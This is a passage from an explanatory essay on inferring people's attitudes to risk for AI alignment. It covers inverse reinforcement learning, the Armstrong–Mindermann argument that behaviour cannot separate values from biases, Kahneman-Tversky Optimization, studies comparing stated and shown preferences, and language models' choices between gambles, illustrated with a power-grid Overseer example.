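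The separation is easier when the learner already knows what the outcomes are worth. In *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and Wei (2026) consider an investor choosing between portfolios with known gains and losses. Their learner starts with a finite list of possible risk attitudes, asks questions with two options, and updates the probability of each attitude after every answer. They prove that a finite set of questions is enough to identify the investor's attitude. Under their assumptions, the chance of error shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of questions, even if the investor sometimes answers against her own attitude.

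For example, the learner could ask the Overseer to choose between a sure 30 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Someone who maximises expected value would take the gamble, while someone with an exponent of 4 would take the sure 30. Suppose the learner initially assigns equal probability to these two attitudes, and an 80% chance that a person's answer matches their attitude. If the Overseer takes the sure amount in five independent questions like this, the odds become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the cautious attitude.

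The method can only choose from the attitudes on its list, and someone has to supply the outcomes' values. In the grid example, the learner doesn't know the value of a blackout. The learner could first use questions about money to determine the overseer's risk function, then use that function to infer how bad she thinks a blackout is. This assumes that she treats risks to money and risks to the grid alike, but people in the insurance experiments treated even equivalent money risks differently.

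### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A designer could try to list every human bias and build the list into the learner, but the learner would again mistake any bias left off the list for a value. Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed that systems learn people's biases alongside their preferences, which avoids the need for a complete list. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot tell which parts of people's behaviour are biases, however much of that behaviour it observes.

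We can divide an explanation of behaviour into what a person wants and a "planner", the procedure that turns her wants into actions. Many combinations of wants and planners would lead the Overseer to choose Plan A.

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Savings, with a blackout at −3,000 | She maximises expected utility |
| Savings, with a blackout at −500 | She gives small chances of loss too much weight |
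| Nothing | She chooses Plan A by habit |
| To choose Plan A | She does what she most wants at that moment |
| Blackouts and wasted money | She does the opposite of what would satisfy her |

Further choices could distinguish the first two explanations. But the others can be extended to fit everything she ever does, so more data can't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. They also cite a theorem about a system that acts without knowing which wants are correct. Whatever it does, its result falls short of the best one, under some set of wants, by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

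Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that choosing the simplest doesn't separate values from biases. The explanation that the overseer wants nothing and acts by habit is barely longer than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both her wants and her planner also adds hardly any length, but a system that served the reversed wants would cause blackouts on purpose.

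Critics have replied that this argument would also rule out using simplicity in physics. We could explain the history of the universe by a law under which exactly those events happen, but few people conclude that simplicity can't help us find the real laws. The explanation we would recognise as correct, even if it is complicated, might also be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour.

This reply weakens the argument about simplicity, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complicated. But a physicist can succeed by predicting events, whereas a system acting for the Overseer could predict every choice she makes without knowing what it needs to know, which is which parts of her behaviour to serve and which to improve on. The reply also doesn't explain how simplicity would distinguish her wants from their exact opposites.

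Reward learning can still work if its designers make assumptions that don't come from the data, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For example, assuming that people don't usually choose what they like least would rule out the idea that the Overseer wants blackouts. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe methods for learning how people plan, either by assuming that people are close to rational or by training on examples of their planning.

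The difficult cases are those on which reasonable people disagree. Even if the learner discovers that the Overseer follows Buchak's rule with an exponent of 4, it can't tell from her choices whether this is a bias or a considered attitude. It could show her the conflicting choices and ask whether she wants to revise them, but someone would have to decide that her considered answer should override her original choice. People knowingly stand by some choices that violate expected utility, so a learner that treated every violation as an error would sometimes overrule her deliberate choices.

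### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Prospect theory has also inspired a way to train language models, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). The best-performing methods at the time learned from people's preferences between pairs of answers, whereas KTO needs only single answers, each labeled desirable or undesirable.

The method gives each answer an implied reward:

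r = ln(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model).

If training has made an answer twice as likely, r is 0.69. If it has made the answer half as likely, r is −0.69. KTO compares r with a reference point z, which estimates how far the model has moved from the original across its answers in general. It then calculates a value for the answer:

v = σ(β(r − z)) if the answer is desirable, or
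v = σ(β(z − r)) if it is undesirable.

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β controls how quickly it flattens. Training adjusts the model to increase v, which makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. As in prospect theory, the value depends on the distance from a reference point, and additional gains or losses matter less the further they are from it.

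KTO leaves out probability weighting because people don't see the full distribution of answers a model could give. It can represent loss aversion by giving undesirable answers more weight, but by default it weights desirable and undesirable answers equally. For most purposes, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable answers between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as the undesirable ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest that giving undesirable answers more weight may work better when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic language.

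KTO matched or beat DPO, a leading pair-based method, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a test of school mathematics, one model scored 53.5% after training with KTO and 40.0% after DPO. The KTO score fell to 49.5% without the reference point and to 42.0% with a straight line in place of the S-shaped curve.

These results show that the curve is useful for training, but not that it describes the people who label the answers. Because the curve is nearly flat at both ends, answers that are very hard for the model to learn from have little effect on KTO training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that many of these answers may have the wrong label, so the curve could help for reasons unrelated to how people feel about gains and losses. They also say that people almost certainly don't judge text the way they judge monetary gambles.

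KTO provides even less evidence about how people choose between distributions, because each label concerns a single answer. It also isn't designed to separate a rater's values from her attitude to risk. If a rater rejects an ambitious computer program because it might not run, KTO trains the model to make such programs less likely. It doesn't record whether she disliked what the program would do or overestimated its chance of failure.

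### The chosen, the stated or the corrected attitude

Even a perfect description of the Overseer's risk attitude wouldn't settle whether a system should adopt it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of two people choosing where to have dinner. Both like a new restaurant more than twice as much as an older one, and both know they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. One takes the chance, and the other books the older restaurant. An AI assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't satisfy them both.

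The report describes two ways to design such an assistant. A "proxy agent" copies its user's attitude to risk, while an "off-the-shelf tool" has an attitude that its developers set or limit to produce good outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare the proxy agent to a personal assistant, who can agree with her client on how to act, and the off-the-shelf tool to a lawyer, who must also follow professional standards. Developers have their own reasons to set limits, since they could be liable for a reckless system.

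The proxy model suits a choice of restaurant better than a choice between power grids. The Overseer acts for a company and its customers, who would suffer most from a blackout and may be more or less cautious than she is. If the system copied her, one person's attitude to risk would govern every decision it made.

If an institution does want to copy her attitude, it must decide whether to learn it from her choices or from her instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. In the experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They also made 13 further choices, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict from either the person's earlier choices or her instructions.

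| Information given to Claude | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Her 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices were enough to do as well as the written instructions, if the choices weren't easy. A standard expected utility model fitted to the 13 choices scored 75%, about as well as Claude. Written instructions seem to have done worse because people found it hard to describe their preferences. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's.

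The advantage of using choices was greatest for people who most often made Allais-type reversals. Each additional reversal reduced prediction accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when the predictions were based on written instructions, but by only 2.6 when they were based on choices. People who made no reversals could communicate about equally well either way. An Overseer with an unusual attitude to risk may therefore have the most trouble putting it into words.

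People were also bad at judging which method suited them. When one method predicted their choices better, only 56% picked it, which wasn't reliably above chance. So an institution couldn't rely on the Overseer to know whether it should use her choices or her instructions.

Ellis and Huang measure success by whether the AI predicts what people do, so the experiment can't show which method leads to better decisions. Suppose the Overseer writes, "Treat a blackout as a loss of 500 and take the plan with the highest average", but keeps choosing Plan A. An AI that followed her instructions would choose Plan B and be scored as wrong, even if she wrote them to stop the AI from repeating her mistakes.

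Different AI models may also resolve such a conflict differently. When models had both kinds of information and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The researchers attribute this to differences in training, though they didn't test that explanation. An institution that gave a model all its information about the Overseer without specifying which kind to follow would be leaving that decision to the model's developer.

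Some researchers want systems to copy people's reasoning even more closely. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns the rules of thumb people use to decide which patient should receive a kidney. For example, someone might consider whether a patient has dependants but not how many. Copying such rules makes a system's decisions easier to explain. But if the Overseer ignores risks below 1 in 1,000, a system that copies the Overseer's rules will ignore them too.

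A system could instead correct her choices, but the result would depend on which departures the designer considers errors. Suppose her choices fit the 1992 estimates and she compares both plans with doing nothing. Removing her probability weighting would switch her choice to Plan B, but removing only her loss aversion would leave her with Plan A.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that matching a person's preferences is the wrong aim for most AI systems. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and those preferences change with the context, so there may be no fixed attitude for a system to learn. The paper proposes that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A system that manages a power grid, for example, could follow a public limit on blackout risk.

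The people negotiating the limit could also misjudge small probabilities, but they could discuss the risk openly and apply one rule to every plan, instead of leaving a machine to infer a rule from one Overseer's past choices. Tan and colleagues still think learning from preferences can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other.

### Replacing the overseer with an AI judge

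An institution could try to avoid human risk biases by asking a language model to choose. In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether prospect theory describes how these models choose. In some tests, the theory often predicted the models' choices, and the wording of a problem affected those choices far more in military scenarios than in civilian ones. Wang and colleagues concluded that the theory fails for language models.

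Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 language models and 360 people on variants of three choices between gambles. The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models, which developers had trained to solve mathematical problems, chose much like someone who always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation with that rule ranged from 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models and was below 0.5 for conversational models.

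Neither group closely resembled people. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with human choices. Conversational models were slightly more like people, but the order of the options and a switch between gains and losses affected them much more. An institution using one to compare Plan A with Plan B should at least ask twice, reversing the order of the plans the second time.

Mathematical training seems to explain much of the difference. When Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family, the versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently made choices closer to the expected payoff rule. Asking a model for a one-sentence explanation also usually brought its choices closer to the rule, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less.

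The researchers also tested whether models chose differently when they saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of the probabilities. All the leading models followed the expected payoff rule less closely when they saw the payoffs. The change was small for the reasoning models GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Most of the open reasoning models also changed considerably. People, in contrast, followed the rule more closely when they saw past payoffs.

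Some of these changes may come from the samples, since a list of 20 outcomes from Plan B would probably contain no blackout. Ge and colleagues combined the results for the two list lengths, though they acknowledge that models can behave noticeably differently depending on the length. The experiment also used only three basic choices, so it can't establish how models would judge a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. The leading models in the experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

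The study also illustrates how hard it is to infer values from choices. When the researchers fitted a version of prospect theory to GPT-5.1's answers, the fitted version predicted those answers almost perfectly, but its estimate of loss aversion was 1,000, the highest number they allowed. Taken literally, this would mean that losses mattered enormously to GPT-5.1, even though it chose much like someone who cares only about expected payoffs. Ge and colleagues warn that their data may not be enough to determine such estimates.

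An AI judge that follows expected payoffs would probably choose Plan B from the Predictor's figures. That would be wrong for an Overseer who values a blackout at −3,000, so someone would have to tell the judge how bad the loss is. If the institution inferred that value from her past choices of Plan A, the judge could reproduce the bias it was meant to remove.
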